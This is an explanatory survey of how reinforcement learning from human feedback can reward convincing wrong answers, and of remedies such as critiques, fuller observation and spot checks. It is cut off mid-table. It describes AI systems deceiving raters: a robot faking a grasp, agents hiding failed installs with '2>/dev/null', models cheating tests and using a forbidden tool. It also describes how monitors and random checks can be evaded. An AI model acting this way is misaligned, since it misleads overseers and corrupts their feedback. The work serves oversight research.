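# Keeping human feedback from rewarding convincing but wrong AI outputs: critiques, fuller observation and checks against ground truth

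## How human approval can reward a convincing wrong answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters judge an AI system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards outputs they rate highly. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it in code. But raters make mistakes, so an answer that only looks right can earn the same reward as one that is right. Researchers have tried three main remedies: showing raters critiques written by a model, letting raters see more of what the AI did or what resulted, and checking a sample of answers against verified truth. A remedy works only if raters accept fewer wrong answers, and they can feel better informed or agree with the AI more often without doing so.

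Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes an early case of misleading behavior. A robot that was supposed to pick things up placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have a grip. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and they report that this dealt with the problem. They don't say how often the illusion fooled evaluators before or after the change.

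### From ratings to a trained model

The 2017 system ran as a loop. The policy, the model in training, acted in a simulated world and produced trajectories, the full sequences of its observations and actions. Raters watched pairs of trajectory segments one to two seconds long and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

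To fit the reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater's choice depends on a hidden reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over two clips, then

P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

and training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. To allow for slips, the team assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Slips of that kind point in no particular direction and wash out over many comparisons. A camera angle that fools every rater in the same way does not wash out. The fitting procedure can account for a steady preference for the false grasp only by assigning the false grasp a high reward, and the policy's training then reinforces it. The contractors' instructions for the robot tasks included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." That is a sensible guard against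 guesswork, but it also ties the reward to whatever the camera happens to show.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 with 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the reward model's score, using about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Developers can repeat the ranking and optimisation with outputs from the newest policy, but most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Relying on old comparisons carries a risk. In earlier work, when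 Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

Some newer methods train the policy without an explicit reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, names Direct Preference Optimization as the most notable of them. Dropping the reward model removes one source of error but does not correct the raters' own mistakes.

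### Correctness, verdict and score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. True correctness is whether the output is what the developer wants, such as a working program or a right answer. Researchers measure it against a gold label, such as the result of a full test suite or the joint judgment of experts with no time limit. The rater's verdict is what one person concludes, typically under time pressure. The reward model's score is an automatic imitation of that verdict, and training increases this score. In the robot hand example, the object was not in the grip, but the rater thought it was, and the score matched the rater's mistaken verdict.

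Much research on "over-optimisation" concerns the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which true reward first rose with the square root of K, a measure of how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and then fell. In their own analysis, which also accounts for the amount of data, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Pushing K much beyond log M therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss.

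In both experiments, however, a large reward model took the place of the human rater, and its scores were also treated as the truth. The results therefore show how well a reward model can stand in for its rater, but they cannot show what happens when the rater is wrong. More data would not help in that case, because further comparisons from people who believe in the false grasp would only train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more exactly.

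### Measuring rater error

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters may give high marks to a wrong answer because it looks convincing (a false positive) and mark down a correct one because they cannot follow it (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that raters accept, and the false negative rate is the share of *correct* outputs that they reject. Overall rater error is the share of all outputs on which the rater's verdict differs from the gold label, so it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the rater.

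Write p for the share of answers that are correct, t for the chance that a rater accepts a correct answer, and f for the false positive rate. Then

approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f

overall error = p·(1 − t) + (1 − p)·f.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) use the first identity for AI judges. Fiedler notes that the identity has the same form when the judge picks the better of two answers.

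In an invented example, half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones. The share of wrong answers that raters accept, f, rises from 0.41 to 0.65, roughly the increase that Wen and colleagues measured after RLHF in one question-answering experiment; the other inputs are invented. Approval climbs from 60.5% to 72.5%, although the model gets no more questions right than before. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from about 34% to about 45%. The table compares this case with other invented ones.

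| Invented case | p | t | f | Approval | Overall rater error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 60.5% | 30.5% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| The model gets more answers right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 72.2% | 24.2% |
| Raters recognise more correct answers | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 68.0% | 23.0% |
| Raters trust the model more | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 72.5% | 27.5% |

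An approval rate of about 72% can come from real progress, more persuasive mistakes or more trusting raters, and a developer can't tell which from approval alone. Average rater accuracy is a poor guide too. It improves in each of the last three rows, yet f stays at 0.41 in two of them and rises to 0.50 in the last. The average includes correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it can rise because raters judge correct answers better, even if they miss the same share of errors. A better model also gives f less weight in the average, without any change in the rater. A rater who accepts everything is 90% accurate on a model that is right 90% of the time, but has a false positive rate of 100%.

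The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what training pays for. One more percentage point of correctness adds t − f points to approval, and one more point of f adds 1 − p. At the starting point those figures are 0.39 and 0.50. Once f has reached 0.65, the return on correctness is down to 0.15, while the return on persuasion is unchanged. Persuasion pays best where p is low, on questions that the model mostly gets wrong. (How hard each kind of improvement is for the policy to find is another question, and the formula has no bearing on it.)

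*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference t − f, in a mathematical analysis of training on noisy verdicts. In its model, training drives out wrong answers if t − f is above zero, makes no systematic progress at zero, and amplifies wrong answers below zero. The rater with t = 0.8 and f = 0.65 would therefore still give a usable signal, but training would be slower. In an experiment reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), random errors also did little harm. With 5% of correct programs going unrewarded, raising the share of wrong programs rewarded from 5% to 50% lowered the peak unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, in single training runs.

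I doubt that this comfort extends to human raters.

Random flips affect all wrong programs equally, but some wrong answers fool people far more than others do. Training shifts the policy towards those answers, so average f rises as training proceeds. Rad and colleagues' equation gives the direction of learning for the rates at a given moment, but it does not describe how the policy changes those rates.

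### Where the three remedies act

Critiques, written comments that point to specific flaws in an output, are meant to lower f. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques because they were concerned that a model with careless evaluators might learn to give answers that look good and exploit human biases. They assume that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer, much as a programmer can confirm a reported bug more easily than find one. But a plausible complaint about a correct answer could lower t, and a critique that misses the real flaw may reassure the rater and raise f.

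Fuller observation also aims to lower f, by showing raters more of the trajectory or its results. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies partial observability, where raters see only part of what happened, and defines two failures that can result. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its performance look better than it is. In overjustification, it puts extra effort into making an impression. One form of fuller observation is hindsight feedback, in which raters wait until they have seen the real or simulated outcome of following the AI's advice. The white lines in the robot scene are another form, although they only made the existing footage easier to read. Extra material lowers f only if raters have the time and skill to use it.

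A spot check verifies a sampled answer against ground truth. Developers can use the results to measure f, to correct the approval figure, or to put the truth in place of the rater's verdict when they compute the reward. For the correction, Lee and colleagues rearrange the approval formula, following a 1978 result by Rogan and Gladen:

p = (approval − f) / (t − f).

This works only with current error rates. In the invented example, a developer who sees 72.5% approval and still believes that f is 0.41 will calculate that 81% of answers are correct, when the true figure is 50%. Fiedler found differences of this kind between models. When the AI judge Mistral Large graded biology answers, t − f was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. It is therefore risky to apply a false positive rate measured before training to the trained policy. The check also has to establish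 the truth by some means other than another quick reading because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers who look over a few examples are human too and can be persuaded in the same way.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Lang and colleagues prove mathematically that raters will reward a certain kind of deception if they see part of a trajectory and choose according to a fixed probability rule, given what they believe happened. The proof applies to raters who fit this description, and it does not provide an estimate of f for actual people.

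Training experiments compare a policy before and after reinforcement learning, so they can show that training changed f. They need gold labels, so Wen and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems that have known answers or test suites. It is uncertain how far the results apply to open-ended work, where nobody knows the correct answers.

Researchers can measure t and f in people most directly by keeping the outputs fixed and varying the help that raters get. But the policy that produced those outputs wasn't trained on feedback from the assisted raters. A policy trained on that feedback might end up making the errors that critiques miss or that the extra footage fails to reveal, and a drop in f on fixed outputs would then overstate the lasting benefit.

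Observing AI systems in use is realistic but reveals little about causes. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Grading evidently still matters in current training, but because so much changed at once, an outside reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from it. Gold labels are also scarce in ordinary use, because people mostly ask AI systems questions they have not already answered.

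## Mathematical models of a rater who sees only part of what the AI did

Suppose an AI agent installs software on someone's computer, and that person judges the work from a log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard error messages. A failed installation then leaves the same log as one the agent never attempted. Lang and colleagues built their model of partial observability around cases like this. They use it to work out exactly what training increases when the rater must guess part of what happened.

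### What training maximises

In the model, a trajectory τ is a series of states of the world, and the agent's actions influence which state comes next. Each state carries a reward, and the return G(τ) adds up the rewards along the way. The rater does not see τ. She sees an observation O(τ), here the log, and forms a belief B(τ′ | o), a probability for each trajectory τ′ that could lie behind the observation o. Her estimate of the return is the average over that belief:

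Ĝ(o) = Σ B(τ′ | o) · G(τ′).

When she compares two logs, she prefers the first with probability

σ(β[Ĝ(o₁) − Ĝ(o₂)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

and a larger β means more consistent choices. This is the choice rule from the 2017 robot and Atari work, with estimated returns in place of true ones. It describes a rather gifted rater. She knows what she values and computes averages without error, so she goes wrong only in her beliefs about what happened.

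Now suppose the designer fits a return function G̃ on the assumption that she saw everything. The fit has to reproduce how often she prefers each option. Because σ never takes the same value twice, it must also reproduce the differences between her estimates:

G̃(τ₁) − G̃(τ₂) = Ĝ(O(τ₁)) − Ĝ(O(τ₂)).

Holding τ₂ fixed gives G̃(τ) = Ĝ(O(τ)) plus a constant, which does not change which policy scores highest. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore favours the policy π with the highest J_obs(π), the average of Ĝ(O(τ)) over the trajectories that π produces. The designer wanted the policy with the highest J(π), the average of G(τ) over those trajectories.

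### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short. Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy. (These are amounts of return, so neither is the false positive rate f.) Lang and colleagues compare a trained policy π with a truly optimal one, π*:

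- π shows *deceptive inflation* if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The rater overestimates it more, and it looks better to her.
- π shows *overjustification* if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The rater underestimates it less, but it does worse.

Neither definition requires intent on the policy's part. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. The paper's example is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

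The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the rater follows the choice rule above, and that training finds a policy that maximises J_obs. If that policy is not truly optimal, and π* does not maximise J_obs, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J,

because on each trajectory the two errors differ by exactly the gap between estimate and truth. The trained policy looks better than π* and is worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must then be larger as well, which can only happen if Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result with a size attached: the gap J_obs − J must grow by at least as much as the true return falls.

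A rater's error does not by itself show that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the rater overrates an optimal policy and others where she underrates a suboptimal one.

Even a shrewder rater cannot always avoid this problem by answering comparisons differently. In an example with three actions, a, b and c, no pattern of answers teaches the policy to choose c, the best action. Actions b and c normally lead to results that look identical, but c occasionally produces the result of a. If the feedback favours the shared appearance of b and c, training picks b, which produces that appearance every time. If it favours a, training picks a.

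### Hidden error messages, with numbers

In the first installation example, the agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes not being told. Let q be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds. If the log confirms that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the rater assigns probability h to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it never having tried.

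After the drivers, the agent has three sensible options:

| Option | True return J | Rater's estimate J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Install with normal logging | 11 − 15(1 − q) | 11 − 15(1 − q) |
| Install and discard errors | 11 − (15 + r)(1 − q) | 11 − (1 − q)[10 + h(5 + r)] |

Discarding errors looks better than normal logging when h is below 5/(5 + r). The chance of success doesn't affect this threshold because the two options differ only after a failure. With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so normal logging looks better only if the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The next table gives true and estimated returns for r = 1.

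| q | h | Stop | Normal logging | Discard errors | Truly best | RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 / −2.0 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 4.5 | Normal logging | Discard errors |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 / −4.4 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 3.3 | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 / −2.0 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −3.4 / −0.7 | Stop | Discard errors |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 / −4.4 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 | Stop | Normal logging |

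In the first row, training gives up half a point of true return to gain a full point of apparent return, which is deceptive inflation. In the second row, a more suspicious rater prevents this. When the installation will probably fail, though, suspicion only replaces one mistake with another, called overjustification. The agent should stop, but the suspicious rater marks down the silent log that stopping leaves, so the agent attempts the installation where the rater can see it, to show that it isn't hiding an attempt.

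When q is between 0 and 1/3, RLHF never trains the AI to stop, whatever the value of h. Discarding errors produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks at least as good to the rater.

In the second example, the agent can use a `--verbose` flag when it installs NumPy, a numerical library. Installing Python earns 1 point, adding NumPy earns 5 more, and a visible failure loses 1. By default the log records only errors, so it doesn't show a successful NumPy installation. The flag makes success visible but subtracts r points because the user would rather not read the long output. Let d be the probability the rater assigns to NumPy being installed when the log shows nothing about it. If installation succeeds with probability q = 0.5 and r = 1, the selected policy changes at d = 0.3. Above that, RLHF teaches the agent to stop after installing Python. At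 d = 0.9, the rater values this at 5.5 points, though it is worth 1. Below 0.3, the agent learns to use the flag, for a true return of 2.5. Installing NumPy without the flag would return 3.0, but RLHF never selects this while the rater is uncertain what an empty log means, because stopping after Python produces the same log as a successful installation with no risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by fitting reward models to the choices of a simulated rater and computing the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the policy changed where the formula predicted, and in the NumPy example, the results matched the predictions in all but four settings. These checks confirm the algebra, but they don't test whether real users read silent logs with anything like a fixed h.

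### When feedback reveals what the rater wants

So far, the designer has wrongly assumed that the rater saw everything. A designer who knew the rater's beliefs could look for a return function that explains her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that, leaving aside a constant, two return functions fit the same feedback exactly when some assignment of rewards to states can produce their difference and that difference averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. They call the set of such differences the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return.

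In the CUDA example it does not, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely. She would then make the same choices if she valued success at 10 points in either case as she would if she valued it at 20 with errors discarded and 0 with normal logging. Even with unlimited feedback, a designer could not tell which values she holds. A designer who guesses the second will train the agent to discard errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

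The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, even though the rater confuses two trajectories there too. A state has the same reward wherever it occurs, so trajectories she can identify determine the value of stopping after Python. The value of a silent success then follows from her average for the silent log.

In simulations of four settings, two from each example, ordinary RLHF missed the best policy every time, while training that took account of the rater's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity explains the one failure. It was also present in one of the successes, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong return function. With ambiguity, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

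Modelling a rater's belief as a probability for every possible trajectory of a computer system is impractical, because nobody holds such a belief and no designer could write it down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore model the rater's beliefs about features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The true return is the sum of each feature's strength times the value she places on it, while her estimate uses the strengths she believes are present. If the designer knows that she mistook a hand held in front of the camera for a real grasp, her approval counts in favour of grasping, and training no longer rewards the false grasp.

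This version also covers a rater who sees the whole trajectory but misjudges it, as someone might with a long mathematical proof. Feedback is then sufficient if every trajectory's true feature strengths are a weighted sum of combinations of strengths that she would believe in after seeing some observation. For example, if a rater thinks programs are correct exactly when they pass the visible tests, we cannot tell from her feedback whether she values correctness or passing tests. Her feedback on a few programs that pass the tests but contain a bug she recognises would be enough to tell.

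The designer does not need to know the rater's exact features either. A broader belief model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and is itself free of ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but they do not test this, as their paper is purely theoretical.

### What fuller observation buys

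If every trajectory looks different and the rater reads each one correctly, her estimate equals the true return, J_obs equals J and both errors vanish. Much less information may be enough. In the CUDA example, adding the agent's commands to the log would suffice, even if the rest of the machine's state stayed hidden. The rater could then tell stopping from a hidden failure, which corrects all four rows of the table, and one kind of success from the other, which removes the ambiguity. The extra material needs to separate trajectories that differ in value and that the policy could swap for one another.

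It also matters whether the agent or the system produces the record. The agent can show the rater more by using the verbose flag, but this serves the user less well. If the system records commands automatically, the agent does not have to choose between showing the rater more and serving the user well.

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about how the environment works, even if she observes nothing. Her estimates would be right on average, though her verdicts on individual logs could still be wrong. For example, a rater who knows that the agent always attempts CUDA and discards errors will read every silence as a failure, setting h to 1, and her estimate of that policy will be right. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, but it shows that part of the problem comes from beliefs that stay fixed while training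 changes the policy, and it suggests some value in telling raters how the current policy behaves.

Some relevant facts do not exist yet when the rater gives her verdict. *RLHS* (2025) raises this objection to the partial-observation model, which stops counting value when the interaction ends. It proposes hindsight feedback because raters mispredict later consequences.

### Can the rater absorb what she is shown?

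Lang and colleagues' model leaves out the effort of reading. It treats a three-line log and a five-thousand-line log alike as observations, and the modeller can make the resulting belief as good or bad as they like. An invented extension adds the effect of skimming. Suppose that, in the first row of the table (q = 0.5, h = 0.5, r = 1), the agent's commands appear in a long log that the rater skims, so that her belief gives weight a to what the log really shows and weight 1 − a to her old guess. Her suspicion after a hidden failure rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5a. RLHF stops favouring hiding only when this exceeds 5/6, so a must be above two thirds. At a = 0.6 she is better informed than before, but RLHF still selects the policy that hides errors. A longer log could therefore undo its own benefit if it lowers a. Experiments are needed to measure how well people find problems in long agent logs.

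Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether more information is always better. They study assistance games, where the AI has no motive to deceive because it shares the human's reward function, though only the human knows what that function is. The AI interferes with observations when it takes an action that leaves the human with less information than another action with the same effects on the world.

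Their first, reassuring result is that there is always an optimal solution without interference if the assistant knows nothing that the human cannot observe for herself. For example, suppose the assistant tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine that keeps no log unless the assistant switches logging on. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running it would lose her half a point on average, so she does not. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gains half a point on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this reveals its errors. Its reward, unlike the RLHF agent's, depends on what she does with the information and not on how she rates the log.

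An assistant that knows more than the user may have good reason to hide things from her. If it knows which of ten CUDA versions are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, it does best to remove the incompatible ones from the list she sees. It wouldn't need to do this if it could message her freely and reliably. An assistant can also interfere with what the user sees to learn her preferences, for example by making two similar computers look like different types to see which type she picks.

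In the case closest to a tired rater, someone chooses between two command options. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page tells her which option is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she expects the better option to be worth 4 on average. She chooses by the same noisy rule as Lang and colleagues' rater, with β = 1, which gives the following results.

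| What she reads | Chance of the wrong choice | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Full manual page | 13.5% | 3.86 |

More information makes her choose worse. Emmons and colleagues attribute this to people being more likely to misread a complicated page, but the formula doesn't include length or difficulty. The extra errors come from the times when she learns that little is at stake and becomes careless. I don't think the result carries over directly to RLHF. This person makes one choice and bears its consequences, whereas a reward model learns from many choices. Because the noise follows a known rule, the designer can still recover the difference in value from how often she prefers each option. Systematic misreading would do more harm, as with the skimming rater above.

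Because people may be unable to read the whole trajectory, Li and colleagues add a monitor, an AI model that sees everything the agent did and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A separate verifier scores the critique +c if it correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −c otherwise. A positive score reduces the agent's reward in proportion. With a perfect verifier, every equilibrium of this game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor, provided that some honest policy is truly optimal and that the expected penalty for any dishonest policy exceeds what it gains from the rater's limited view. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if its expected score is always off by less than c/2 and the penalty meets a stricter condition.

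They tested the method on small open models (Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B and 8B), with automatic scoring in place of human raters. In one task, the agents answered questions by searching and also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised use of the tool to at least 99.7%. Further training against a monitor that kept learning reduced it to 0.0%, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool. With a monitor that did not learn, final use of the tool ranged from 25% to 97%, depending on the model.

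The verifier mattered just as much. In two of the six versions, its estimated error was above c/2, and the agents kept using the forbidden tool almost every time. In the other four, the estimate was below c/2, and the agents used the tool less than 0.5% of the time. These results fit the theorem but don't directly confirm it, because the reported estimate is twice the larger of the verifier's average error rates for missed and false accusations, whereas the theorem limits the error on every input. A verifier can do well on average and still fail every time on one kind of trajectory, and an agent that finds that kind can exploit the failure, as the robot hand in front of the camera did.

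## What checking a random sample of answers can deter and measure

A developer who could check every answer against the truth would not need raters, but most can check only a sample. They can use the sample to change the rewards of the checked answers so that training no longer rewards convincing mistakes, to estimate how often raters err, or to set raters' pay so that raters don't gain by reading carelessly. A sample large enough for one of these purposes may be much too small for another.

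Ratings alone cannot reveal whether some accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training on an automatic checker's verdicts. Two training runs could have the same prompts, checker and random draws, but with every accepted answer correct in one run and some wrong in the other. Because training uses only the verdicts, both runs produce identical answers, rewards and updates, so an alarm computed from those records must go off in both or in neither. The same reasoning applies to a rater whose verdicts are fixed. Outside knowledge of the task or a spot check can distinguish the two cases.

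### Making convincing mistakes unprofitable

Suppose the policy has no correct answer to a question. It can give a wrong one that the rater accepts with probability f, earning 1 if she accepts it and 0 if she does not, or it can admit failure and earn h. The developer checks a random share q of answers and gives each wrong answer found this way a reward of −L. The wrong answer stops paying when

(1 − q)f − qL < h, or equivalently q > (f − h) / (f + L).

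With f = 0.65 and h = 0.3, q must exceed about 21% if L is 1 and about 6% if L is 5. The table gives the minimum q for other values, with h still at 0.3.

| Chance that the rater accepts the wrong answer | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 27% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.65 | 54% | 21% | 6% |
| 1.00 | 70% | 35% | 12% |

Deterrence depends on the chance f that the particular wrong answer is accepted, not on the average over all wrong answers. A developer who measures an average f of 0.41 and checks 10% of answers at L = 1 will deter typical mistakes but not an answer that fools 65% of raters. Since training shifts the policy towards the answers that fool people most, the bottom row is the safest guide.

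Rewarding honest admissions of failure reduces the number of checks needed. If admissions earned nothing, the minimum share of answers to check at f = 0.65 and L = 1 would rise from 21% to 39%. But a policy that earns almost as much for giving up as for succeeding will give up on questions it could have answered. A large penalty also leads a policy to give up too often, because it is often uncertain whether its answer is right. Suppose that raters accept 80% of correct answers, that a checked correct answer earns 1, and that q is 25%. At L = 1, answering earns more than admitting failure if the answer has more than about a 10% chance of being right. At L = 5, the threshold is 66%, so the policy would withhold many answers that are more likely right than wrong.

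The inequality also assumes that the policy cannot predict the checks. If the developer checks only questions with numerical answers, q is zero for all other questions, and the policy can learn to be persuasive rather than honest on those. Using a detector to pick suspicious agent runs for checking has a milder form of this weakness, because a fixed budget then leaves fewer checks for mistakes that look innocent.

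Another assumption is that training applies the full penalty, which some methods prevent. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that this scaled reward cannot fall below −(K − 1)/√K in a group of K answers. For 16 answers, the floor is −3.75. As the penalty on one caught answer grows, its scaled reward approaches that floor and the other 15 all approach +0.25, including any wrong answers that escaped the check. Increasing the penalty L therefore cannot simply replace increasing q.

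Finally, checks must catch enough mistakes for the policy to learn from. In a batch of 256 answers, a trick that appears in 1% of them occurs two or three times. At q = 6%, a check catches it about once every six or seven batches. Even if the average reward is right, the policy could keep using the trick for a long time before the penalties have much effect.

Training experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues come close to testing the inequality directly. A small language model wrote programs that had to pass a test, and it could cheat by supplying its own test function. Cheating always passed, so f = 1. An honest failure earned no more than a rejected answer (h = 0), and a caught cheat lost as much as a pass gained (L = 1). By the inequality, checks would need to cover more than half of the passing programs to deter cheating. The researchers checked 33%, so cheating still earned 1.52 points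 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. In three runs with random checks of individual programs, cheating rose from about 24% of answers at the start to between 46% and 56% near the end.

Under the same budget rule, they then checked every passing program for the prompts where the fewest had passed. GRPO rewards a successful cheat most when few other answers in its group pass. A lone pass among 16 answers gets a scaled reward of +3.75, but one of 15 passes gets only +0.25. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps, with about half as many checks. In effect, q was 1 where cheating earned the largest reward and 0 where it earned the smallest. The result depended on penalizing a caught cheat more than an ordinary failure. When the two scored the same, cheating spread to groups that the checks did not reach.

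Raising the penalty to make up for rare checks worked less well than targeting the checks. In an arithmetic task with 28% of passes checked, the researchers set the reward for a caught cheat at −5.94, so that cheating would earn the same on average as under full checking. This reduced cheating, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the targeted checks. The researchers also calculated the average push that training gives to cheating in a group of four cheats and four honest failures. It was +0.468 without checks, −0.468 with full checking and +0.016 with the enlarged penalty, which is almost no deterrent.

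Moya and colleagues needed to check only a quarter of accepted answers, but they did more than lower the reward for caught mistakes. They used the checks to work out which changes to the policy would make accepted errors less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. In a digit-replacement task whose checker looked only at the last two of twelve digits, ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. Training with this correction raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

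### Estimating how often raters err

Suppose raters accept 65 of 100 wrong answers. The standard error of the estimated f is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or 4.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 74%. This sample is large enough to distinguish an f of 65% from one of 41%, but too small to confirm a modest improvement. A developer would need nearly 1,500 wrong answers with the remedy, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 60%.

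Only wrong answers count towards these totals. If the model is right 90% of the time, a developer has to check about 1,000 random answers to find 100 wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that verdicts are independent. If ten raters judge ten answers each, and verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 4.8 to about 6.6 points.

If 300 random checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce no errors in 300 checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Which error rate this bounds depends on which answers the developer sampled. If the sample is 300 wrong answers and raters rejected all of them, f is probably below 1%. If it is 300 accepted answers and all prove correct, probably at most about 1% of accepted answers are wrong, but f could still be 100%. For example, if a rater accepts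 everything from a model that is right 99.5% of the time, there is a 22% chance that all 300 sampled answers are correct. Random checks can also miss rare tricks, since 300 checks have only a 26% chance of including a fault that occurs once in a thousand answers.

Developers can also combine a few checks with many ratings to estimate how often the model is right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, devised a method for pairing plentiful machine-learning predictions with scarce verified data, and ratings can take the place of the predictions. Count a verdict as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the truth as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Then

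estimated share correct = approval on the unchecked answers − average of (verdict − truth) on the checked answers.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_v²/N), where σ_d² is the variance of verdict minus truth over the n checked answers, and σ_v² is the variance of the verdicts on the N unchecked ones. In an invented case, raters judge 10,000 unchecked answers and 400 checked ones, and half of the answers are correct. In the checked sample, raters accept 130 of the 200 wrong answers and reject 40 of the 200 correct ones. The approval rate therefore overstates the share of correct answers by (130 − 40)/400, or 22.5 percentage points, and subtracting this lowers the estimate from 72.5% to 50%. The table compares these raters with much better ones.

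| | Raters accept 80% of correct and 65% of wrong answers | Raters accept 95% of correct and 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 72.5% | 52.5% |
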